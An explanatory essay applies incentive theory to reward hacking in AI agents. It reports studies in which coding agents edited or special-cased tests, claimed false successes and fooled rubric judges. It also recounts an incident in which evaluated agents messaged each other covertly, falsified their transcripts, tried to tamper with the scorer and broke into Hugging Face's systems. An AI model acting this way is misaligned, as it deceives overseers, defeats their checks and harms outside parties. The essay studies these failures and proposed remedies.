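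Most experiments of this kind require someone to judge which successes were honest. Zhong and colleagues removed that need by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test counts the function as correct only if it reports that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, but an agent can pass by adding a line that gives the wrong answer for 7. Any pass is therefore evidence that the agent put passing the test ahead of following the instructions.

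One set had 103 short, self-contained problems, and the other had 349 repairs to real software projects with many files. Each task came in two versions. The researchers changed a single expected answer to make the one-off version, and added a test that contradicted an existing one to make the conflicting version. For the repairs, they checked that neither the original correct solution nor an empty one could pass.

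The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told not to modify them, and to stop and explain if they found a wrong test. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off repairs and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short one-off problems.

The methods varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade in capital letters. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some wrote code that recognised the test and gave it a special answer, some counted calls to a function so that it could return different results for the same input, and some redefined when two values count as equal. Stronger models generally gamed the tests more, although the newer Claude models did so less than an older one. Agents gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original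 was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut through a large project takes some understanding of the project.

They then varied the instructions and, separately, let agents end the task by submitting a phrase to ask for a human. The table shows how often models passed the conflicting versions.

| Change | Type of task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
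| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs to projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Repairs to projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for a human | Repairs to projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a human | Repairs to projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Part of the fall from 92 to 1 per cent may come from how loose the loosest instructions were. They told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass under those instructions isn't clearly disobedience. On the repairs, which look more like a programmer's job, strict wording made much less difference. The option to ask for a human worked far better there for OpenAI's models, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. One reading is that an agent that has to keep submitting something will eventually submit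 something bad. The effect of repeated attempts modestly supports this. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised honest passes on the original repairs from 80 to 83 per cent and dishonest passes on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

Hiding the tests from the agents reduced gaming almost to zero, but it also made them worse at the original tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their honest performance and stopped gaming that relied on editing, but it did not stop agents from writing special answers for particular tests.

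*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that contradictory tasks are artificial and may show only that models exploit bad specifications. However, it reports that models also gamed difficult, realistic tasks that involved making software run faster, where an honest solution existed. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues checked a sample of suspicious runs on the unaltered benchmarks and found that most were real gaming.

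Results from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted through several generations of models. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on software repairs. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Whether that is gaming depends on what the principal wants. A customer with a broken program may be delighted with an existing fix, but an evaluator learns almost nothing from it about whether the agent can repair programs.

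It is less clear whether more capable models game more. Cursor found that they generally did, though OpenAI's models were an exception, while the benchmark SpecBench found less gaming among more capable models. The studies used different tasks and definitions, so their findings may not conflict.

### A score with three values

Gaming also makes it hard to find out what a system can do. METR (2026) had this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's *time horizon*. It gives the model software tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

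Sol gamed more of these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR left them out, and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. That is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

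An example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one and games six. If gaming counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent. If the evaluator discards the gamed tasks, the rate is 75 per cent but is based on only four tasks. If gaming counts as success, the rate is 90 per cent. The evaluator wants to know how many of the six gamed tasks the agent could have solved honestly, but can't tell from these runs because the agent didn't try.

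Running more tasks would not settle this, because the agent would game those too. The estimates are also subject to statistical error. METR's 95 per cent interval was 5 to 40 hours when it counted gamed attempts as failures. When it excluded those attempts, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

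This is an instance of Strathern's version of the law, in which the measure itself stops being a good measure. A principal can't tell from a time horizon somewhere between 11 and 270 hours whether Sol can do a week's work unaided, or how it compares with its rivals. Transformer compares the measure to a scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

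METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a sensible fallback but weak evidence, because a model can depart from the trend and the other scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had a legal right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

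METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect and report this gaming, it would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. But METR says it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, since that could mean the model had learned to avoid detection.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well two models could attack computer systems, so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents in closed environments without internet access, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical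 Report*.

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It traces the attack to the agents' efforts to fool the scoring program. Its statements about what agents "believed" or "wanted" are based largely on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought and in messages to each other.

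Each task in the evaluation, ExploitGym, gave an agent a program with a specified weakness and asked it to obtain a hidden code using only that weakness. The benchmark's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

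Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct code for any task. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so they could have achieved a perfect score by submitting these codes. But they had read the published paper on the benchmark, and concluded from it that a scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any improperly obtained answer.

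So the agents tried to disguise improper answers to pass a check that did not exist. Groups of them tried to falsify the record, replace their targets with easier ones and interfere with the scoring. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of other runs of the evaluation, which could contain clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they gained access to parts of the company's production systems and copied some private material.

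These agents did not return to the permitted method when they feared a check on their conduct. For many of them that method could not work, so the imagined check only made gaming take more work, and agents with budgets for several days could do that work. Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical agent, which alters a simulator to pass its tests, no longer seems far-fetched, although the ExploitGym agents had not managed to alter the scoring by the time the investigators' records end.

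The two August reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to solve the evaluation tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding legitimate solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had none. This second account fits the details better, because an agent that was only trying to solve its task would have had little use for a forged record. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes closer to this account by describing the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

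But a wish for a higher score doesn't explain everything either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. A delegate that cared only about its own score would have refused. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The score seems to explain the group's goal better than each agent's reasons for joining in.

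OpenAI had warnings. In May, during training, it accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files the agent could not reach, and the agent tried to break out to the internet to get them. Other agents with similar problems began leaving each other notes. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the shared service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

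The research model had been in training while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. Rogero argues that this training reinforced cooperative searching for exploits, and cites work by Anthropic in which learning to game led to other misconduct. This is a plausible explanation for the behaviour in July, but nobody has yet shown how much the training contributed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

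The outside report has other limits, which the investigators describe at length. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught a number of its errors but cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

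### Misunderstanding the user, or knowing better

An agent that changes a test may have misunderstood the request, perhaps by taking "make the tests pass" literally or thinking the test was out of date. Or it may have understood what the user wanted and gamed the score anyway. Clearer instructions help only with a misunderstanding.

One way to test whether gaming comes from misunderstanding is to remove the ambiguity from the instructions. Explicit instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's gaming on the short problems, which suggests that it had treated the tests as the real request until told otherwise. On the software repairs, it received equally explicit instructions and still gamed more than half of the conflicting tasks. METR's polite request, "Please do not cheat," also left little room for confusion, so the results of that experiment are hard to explain by misunderstanding.

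The agents' notes are more direct evidence that they knew they were misbehaving. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that, during training, wrote of wanting to "fudge" a result and ended a plan with "Let's hack." In the Hugging Face incident, agents recognised that their activity was out of scope and unethical. Their attempts to disguise it also suggest that they knew, since an agent that thinks its method is acceptable has no reason to forge the record. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7 per cent successfully falsified small parts of them as a trial. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote of deceiving the automated scorer and never of deceiving people, so the evidence of knowing misconduct is stronger than the evidence of hostility to the principal.

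Many cases fall somewhere in between. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of gaming episodes, and often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. When a test contradicted its task, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to suit the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older behaviour. Programmers sometimes have good reasons to provide such support. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and an AI monitor accepted the explanation.

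Training may make a model more likely to put the grader ahead of people. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which tested how o3 behaved when what people wanted conflicted with what the grading program would reward. The model favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Such a model could correctly answer questions about what users want and still not act on it.

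### What staged tests leave out

The 54 per cent rate is for tasks with no honest way to pass, so it does not mean that an agent games half of the work people give it. If one request in fifty contained a hidden contradiction, and an agent gamed half of those, the problem would affect one request in a hundred. Nobody has good figures for how often real requests are contradictory or impossible. OpenAI set the impossible spreadsheet task in May without intending to, which suggests that some such requests arise by accident.

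The models may also behave differently because they can tell that they are being tested. The one-week replication found signs that o3 recognised this, and METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. It isn't clear whether this makes tests overstate or understate the problem. An agent may use tricks it would avoid in a customer's code if it takes the task for a puzzle, but it may behave better than usual if it suspects an inspection.

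Conditions in tests also differ from those in products. OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses in its products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But customers give agents access to real files, accounts and payment systems, which most tests leave out.

The most relevant evidence comes from transcripts of real coding sessions, which Transluce, a research organisation, examined in August 2026 for false claims of success and for steps that weakened monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts were severe cases. These behaviours overlap with gaming but are not the same. An agent can overstate its work without altering a test, and an agent that writes a special answer to pass one test may give a closing summary with nothing suspicious in it.

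Counting such cases is harder in ordinary work than in ImpossibleBench, where every pass meant that the agent had gamed the tests. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on transcripts known to contain gaming. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger repairs. A company using similar monitors on its agents could miss about half of the gaming in its most complicated code.

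## When a better measure helps and when it does not

When a principal discovers gaming, fixing the score is sometimes enough. AT&T once rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and soon found that its programs were longer than necessary. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, repeats the story as an example of a score that encourages useless work. The company could have closed this loophole just by no longer counting lines. Well-designed tests were also part of why teacher bonuses worked in Andhra Pradesh.

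### Adding measures until the score points the right way

In the kitchen example, the contractor could save days by organising the trades (a₁), which gained the homeowner 3 per unit, or by closing up untested walls (a₂), which lost her 1 per unit. The best bonus for days saved produced a surplus of only 1, out of a possible 4.5.

Now suppose a building inspector counts the walls that the contractor closes too early, and that this count equals a₂. The homeowner can pay 3 for each day saved and deduct 4 for each of these walls. The contractor's pay then varies with

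3(a₁ + a₂) − 4a₂ = 3a₁ − a₂,

which is exactly what his work is worth to her. He puts 3 units of effort into organising and none into hurried walls, and the surplus rises to 4.5.

The same method works for any number of measures. Let y₁ be the list of how much each action raises the first measure, y₂ the list for the second, and so on, and let s₁, s₂, … be the pay per unit of each. As before, f lists how much each action helps the principal. The distortion disappears if she can find weights for which

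s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₘyₘ = kf, with k above zero.

In words, the weighted sum of the measures must point in the direction of the true objective.

The accounting researchers Feltham and Xie published a formula for the best weights in 1994. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, restates it for a delegate who doesn't mind risk. If no weights satisfy the condition, the principal should choose the weighted sum closest to the direction of f. Her share of the full surplus is then the squared cosine of the angle between that sum and f, as with Baker's single measure. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proves that suitable weights always exist if she has at least as many measures as the delegate has tasks, and no measure repeats a combination of the others. Fewer measures can be enough, for example a single one that already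 points in the direction of f.

Budde applies this to the balanced scorecard, a management system that combines financial results with other measures, such as customer surveys. Its inventors, Kaplan and Norton, worried that a bonus based on a weighted sum would let a manager earn a lot by excelling at a few measures and neglecting the rest. They suggested paying the bonus only when every critical measure passes a threshold. Budde finds no theoretical basis for the worry if the measures together capture the firm's objective and the weights are right, because a neglectful manager would then be overpaid only by luck. But if the scorecard has no redundant measures, the contract needs every measure. If the contractor disputes the inspector's count and no court can settle it, the homeowner is back to paying for days.

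### What extra measures cost

The weights that remove distortion may also add risk. A deduction of 4 per wall, for example, multiplies the variance from the inspector's mistakes by 16. Thiele shows that if the delegate is risk-averse, the principal usually shouldn't correct the delegate's priorities completely, even when she has enough measures to do so. She does better to accept some distortion in return for steadier pay, except in the special case where the pattern of noise suits the pattern of effort costs.

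Measurement also costs money. In Thiele's model, the principal buys information until a little more would cost more than it gains her. The worse her free measure is, the more she buys, but she still ends up with less profit than a principal who started with a better one. Thiele assumes rather than shows that a perfect measure is prohibitively expensive. The principal can also hire a supervisor to do the measuring, but the supervisor is another delegate, who needs a reason to measure carefully.

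A new measure may only move effort from one valuable task to another. In the early 1990s the business school at the University of Rochester changed its evaluations and rewards to encourage better teaching. Brickley and Zimmerman, in a study Thiele cites, found that teaching improved significantly and research output fell. Whether the change was a success depends on how much the school valued each.

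The most serious difficulty is that the principal has to know which actions to measure. Under the original bonus of 1 per day, the surplus fell to −7 when the contractor discovered that he could skip the waterproofing, which saves 2 days and loses 3 of value per unit of effort. Under the improved contract, which pays 3 per day, he puts 6 units of effort into skipping it and the surplus falls to −31.5. Fixing the known loophole had justified a stronger bonus, which made the unknown loophole far more damaging. If the homeowner learns of it, she can add a third measure and deduct 9 for each unit of missing waterproofing, which restores the surplus of 4.5.

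### The claim that some quality always goes unscored

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that AI developers will always be in the position of the homeowner who missed the waterproofing. They start from four premises:

1. The quality of the work has more than one dimension.
2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
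4. The agent has finite resources to divide among the dimensions.

They conclude that an optimised agent will put less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the principal would like, whatever training method the developers use. They acknowledge that this is a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion, but they add a way to predict where the neglect will occur.

In their model, dimension i is worth wᵢ to the principal and the score pays rᵢ for it. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how far the score drives the agent, as opposed to the agent's own concern for what the principal wants. The agent acts as if a covered dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing by the true worth gives the *distortion index*:

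Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension, and

Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an uncovered one.

Suppose a contractor has 30 hours to divide between speed, tiling and waterproofing, each of which the homeowner values at 1. The score weights speed at 2, tiling at 1.2 and waterproofing at 0, and λ is 0.8. The indices are 1.8, 1.16 and 0.2. If his results on each grow with the square root of the time he spends on it, he spends about 21 hours on speed, 8.7 on tiling and a quarter of an hour on waterproofing, while the homeowner would have wanted 10 hours on each.

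The index ranks the three correctly. But Wang and Huang also claim that a dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort. Tiling has an index of 1.16 and gets too little. Because the hours are limited, whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how well it is rewarded compared with the others.

Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, so they could compute the index before releasing a system. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model will score pleasing answers too highly and the index will predict flattery. The developers still need to estimate what each quality is really worth, and the ranking will omit any quality that nobody has listed.

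### Testing the premises

The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute. But the model also assumes that the agent always uses all its resources, and the teachers in Andhra Pradesh did not.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because it considers only the number of dimensions and not how much each one matters. If the score in the last example rewarded speed and tiling at the correct rate of 1 but omitted waterproofing, the homeowner would lose 11 per cent of the best possible value. If waterproofing were worth a twentieth as much as each of the others, the loss would be 0.04 per cent. Wang and Huang concede that the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality. But adding up separate values can make a dimension look minor when it isn't. Bad waterproofing eventually ruins the tiles as well, so the importance of waterproofing may become clear only after the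 contractor has neglected it.

An evaluator could also judge the whole job at once and give it a single mark. A mark equal to 3a₁ − a₂ gives the contractor exactly the right incentives, because the principal only has to point him in the right direction and doesn't need to reconstruct every detail of his work from the mark. Wang and Huang argue that a single mark covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the judge, and so discards almost all the information about quality. But their formula rules out a mark like 3a₁ − a₂ by assuming that the evaluation looks at some dimensions and ignores the rest. Such a mark is very hard to produce in practice, and Marklund and colleagues' information bound suggests that it could be impossible when the agent is very capable and the environment is complex.

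### Do more tools make evaluation hopeless?

Wang and Huang make their boldest claim about AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Each tool can fail alone or in combination with another, for instance when an agent copies an outdated price from a web page into an order. With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair matters, a developer has 55 things to check with 10 tools (10 tools and 45 pairs) and 5,050 with 100 tools. Five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but only 10 per cent with 100. Coverage tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

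The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the fraction of pairs that interact stays constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend this assumption by saying that tools with no interactions would be no better together than apart. But tools can have some interactions without having that many. If each of T tools interacts with at most six others, there are at most 4T things to check, so five checks per tool will always cover them. Engineers try to build software in this modular way partly to keep testing manageable.

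One check can also cover many interactions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use a customer-service benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the correct state, regardless of the sequence of tools the agent used. Such a check would miss damage outside the database. And if one unguarded combination of tools is enough for a break-in, covering most combinations gives limited protection. Quadratic growth is therefore plausible for an agent with broad access to many connected systems, but less so for one with a few well-separated tools. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the unscored qualities, but they report no such experiment.

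They also claim that distortion worsens as coverage shrinks, which is inconsistent with their own model. The table assumes that all dimensions are equally valuable, that the score rewards each dimension it covers by the right amount, that quality again grows with the square root of effort, and that λ is 0.8.

| Share of dimensions scored | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
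| 50% | 83% |
| 17% | 75% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 0% | 100% |

The agent puts 96 per cent of its effort into the scored dimensions when the score covers half of all dimensions, but only about a fifth when it covers one in a hundred. In the latter case, it spreads the rest evenly over the unscored dimensions because it cares about the principal's wishes. Wang and Huang's proof relies on an earlier theorem, which shows that distortion exists but not that it grows as coverage falls.

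The last row resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage and has the same weakness, because it assumes that the delegate works just as hard with no score. Developers who need a score to train a useful agent can't realistically do without one. The result also depends heavily on λ. When λ is 0.99, an agent scored on one dimension in a hundred delivers only about 20 per cent of the best value. So the danger Wang and Huang describe is real for an agent that cares about almost nothing except its score, but for other agents the number of unscored dimensions is a poor guide to the damage.

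### When the delegate can weaken the evaluation

Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent will stop taking the evaluation as given and spend part of its resources making its work harder to assess. They call this the *Campbell regime*, after Donald Campbell. A weak agent gains more by doing the work, but as its resources grow, each further improvement in the work adds less, until the agent gains more by obscuring the work. The principal could then be worse off with a more capable agent. Wang and Huang say they have not proved the conjecture and that it needs stronger assumptions than their theorems.

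The Hugging Face incident gives the idea some support, since agents there tried to falsify records and interfere with the scoring. But many of those agents had impossible tasks, so their behaviour doesn't show a threshold at which honest work stops being worthwhile. Attempts to strengthen the evaluation can also backfire. If developers include a monitor's findings in the score, training can teach an agent to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

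### Judges with a list of criteria

Many AI developers are already trying to broaden what they measure. For tasks without a single checkable answer, they have a language model grade each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question, and use the grade as the training score. The criteria for a medical question might be that the response gives a safe dose, mentions side effects and tells the patient when to see a doctor.

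Adding more criteria won't help much if the same judge applies the same bias to all of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery and for answers that claim to be correct. Gaming occurs when training increases the bias part of the score instead of the quality.

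In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained models on medical and science rubrics, then scored their answers to unfamiliar questions with both the training judge and a stronger one. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Randomly removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step was the most effective remedy, and it barely reduced scores on the kind of question used in training. The stronger judge was also an AI system, so agreement with it is only indirect evidence of quality.

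Other researchers try to repair the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who saw models add long self-evaluations to fool the judge and proposed criteria that penalise such tricks. It also cites a finding that fixed rubrics become outdated as the model changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for defects before training starts, and its developers see it as a supplement to safeguards during training.

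Quinn and colleagues instead derive the rubric from cases where they know whether the agent succeeded. Their main concern was false passes, where a judge approves a failed attempt, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service while a false fail usually only means another try. Their rubric reduced the rate of false passes in the customer-service tasks from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent. They describe this as a drop of roughly half, but it is a third, a difference of three attempts. The judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes was not significantly better than with a generic rubric. They also tested the judge on a fixed set of attempts, so the result doesn't show how accurate it would be once an agent trained against it.

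### Simpler scores and narrower jobs

The economist Daron Acemoglu takes the opposite approach in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He blames the recent break-ins by AI agents on training that relentlessly optimises imperfect numbers, such as user approval and task completion. Developers adjust the whole model for each new number, and he suspects this distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he admits nobody can be sure. In the Korea Times version of the essay, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game and, more importantly, applications limited to narrow domains, with metrics calibrated to each. If developers optimise a model for legal work and customers use it only for that, optimising it for a good score shouldn't cause broader problems.

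The advice to keep measures simple is doubtful. AT&T's line count and Wells Fargo's count of products per customer were both simple, and employees gamed both. A simple score helps if it is easier to verify, but a principal with fewer measures has fewer ways to correct the delegate's priorities.

Narrowing the job is more promising because it leaves fewer actions to measure and fewer tools that can interact. It limits how far damage spreads but does not prevent gaming within the domain, as the coding agents that rewrote their tests show. It is also more a restriction on what the delegate may do than a better measure, and the economist Joshua Gans objects to it for that reason in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He argues that such "walls on use" would prevent most of the experiments through which people have found uses for AI, and leave the rest to a few organisations. He would rather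 deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with people. That is reasonable when harms appear quickly and someone can reverse them, but it would not help much with waterproofing that fails after eight years.

### Deciding whether to fix the measure

A principal can more easily decide whether to try a new measure if she starts with a particular harmful action rather than the whole score. The measure is worth trying if it lets someone detect that action before she rewards the work, if the delegate can't easily fake the reading, and if detection costs less than the harm it prevents. She should keep the bonus the same size at first, since a larger one would give the delegate more reason to exploit any loophole she has missed.

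She then needs to check the true outcome separately on a sample of the work. If it improves along with the score, the repair has probably worked, but if only the score improves, the delegate has found another way to raise it. One more repair may be sensible. If the delegate keeps finding new ways to game the score, her list of the delegate's possible actions is too incomplete for this method, and she should change the arrangement. If a single undiscovered action could cause a loss she can't bear, she should change the arrangement without waiting for repairs to fail, because a sample is unlikely to catch a rare disaster in advance.

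The homeowner can ask an inspector to check the waterproofing before the tiles go up, which costs little and is early enough for the contractor to fix any faults. But no count of days or defects will show whether the contractor's advice is honest. If the contractor recommends a new boiler, she would do better to ask a heating engineer who won't be selling her one whether she needs it.

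## Weaker incentives and limited optimisation

A homeowner who can't improve how she scores a contractor can still limit the harm the scoring does. She can keep counting days but tie less of the contractor's pay to them. An AI developer can likewise keep an imperfect reward model but limit how strongly training optimises for it. Both accept a somewhat lower score to protect things that nobody measures.

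### Fixed pay and capped bonuses

Fixed pay is the strongest form of this approach, because it removes the reward for neglecting unscored work. It is the best contract available for Holmstrom and Milgrom's home contractor. The main drawback is reduced effort. Flat-wage workers in the Fujian factories produced far more when they could earn a bonus. An employer who withholds the bonus to protect quality gives up that output, which may not be worthwhile if defects are cheap to fix.

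One compromise is to cap the bonus, paying the full rate up to a certain score and nothing for further gains. In the kitchen example, with a bonus of 1 per day, the contractor saved 6 days instead of 2 once he discovered that he could skip the waterproofing, and the surplus fell from 1 to −7. If the homeowner had capped the bonus at 2 days, the contractor would have saved 2 days in the least tiring way, by putting a third of a unit of effort into organising, a third into hurried walls and two-thirds into skipping the waterproofing. The surplus would have been about −1.7.

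So the cap removes his reason to take the wrong actions any further, but it doesn't stop him from choosing them. The homeowner also loses nothing by setting it until he finds the loophole, since he would have stopped at 2 days anyway. That depends on her knowing roughly what honest work can achieve, because an honest contractor stops early if the cap is too low. A delegate close to a cap can also push results into the next period, much as the managers at Heinz moved their shipment dates.

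Weak incentives also make a job less attractive to able people. Suppose a second contractor finds effort half as burdensome as the first, and neither knows about the waterproofing trick. With an uncapped bonus, the able contractor saves 4 days. After allowing for effort, he is 2 better off than on the fixed fee alone, and the ordinary contractor is 1 better off. The cap cuts the able contractor's gain to 1.5 and leaves the ordinary one's unchanged. If a neighbour offers the same terms without the cap, only the able contractor has a reason to leave. The homeowner may not always regret losing him, because some of the people who do best under an uncapped score are unusually good at cutting corners.

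### Deferred pay

Deferred pay keeps the incentive but postpones part of the money until hidden damage has had time to appear. Suppose the contractor earns an extra £400 now by skipping the waterproofing, which raises the chance of a leak from 2 to 10 per cent within two years and from 10 to 60 per cent within eight years. The homeowner holds back part of the contractor's pay, which the contractor loses if the shower leaks.

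If she pays after two years, skipping the waterproofing adds 8 percentage points to his chance of losing the money, so the payment must be worth £5,000 to him today to outweigh the £400. If she pays after eight years, skipping it adds 50 points, so £800 is enough. But people prefer to have money sooner, and if the contractor discounts later payments at 10 per cent a year, she has to promise about £6,050 in two years' time or £1,715 in eight.

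The longer delay is cheaper here because it gives better evidence, but it puts more risk on the contractor. Even if he does the job properly, he has a 10 per cent chance of losing the eight-year payment to bad luck, so he will want a higher fee. He must also trust the homeowner not to invent a leak, and stay in business long enough to collect. A small firm that needs cash for next month's wages may turn the job down, however good its work. Deferral also protects only against harm that eventually shows and that someone can trace to the contractor, so it does nothing about dishonest advice that the homeowner never discovers.

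### Choosing at random from the best

An AI system in training has no wage to cap, so developers have to limit the optimisation itself. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, the *quantiliser*, in a 2016 workshop paper. Its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base policy, such as the way people usually do the task. It ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of what the base policy would do, and picks at random from those. If q is 1, it imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser, restricted to actions the base policy might take.

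Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The actions it keeps stay in their old proportions but now have to fill the whole probability, so each rises to D(a)/q. The actions it discards fall to zero, and an action on the borderline lands in between. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

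expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.05, the quantiliser's is at most 0.02.

Suppose the base policy picks at random, with equal probability, from 1,000 plans, one of which is a disaster with a harm of 1. A quantiliser with q = 0.05 picks at random from the 50 plans with the highest scores. At worst, the disaster is among those 50, and the quantiliser chooses it one time in 50. A maximiser would choose the disaster every time if it had the highest score. The method's main attraction is that the developer doesn't need to know which plan is the disaster, or even what sort of harm to look for.

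A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the bound on harm. If the 1,000 plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best fraction q has an average score of about 1 − q/2. The largest possible harm, in the same units, is 0.001/q, so the guaranteed result is 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q. This is about 0.5 for pure imitation (q = 1), 0.955 at q = 0.05 and 0.895 at q = 0.01. In this example, most of the benefit comes from mild selection.

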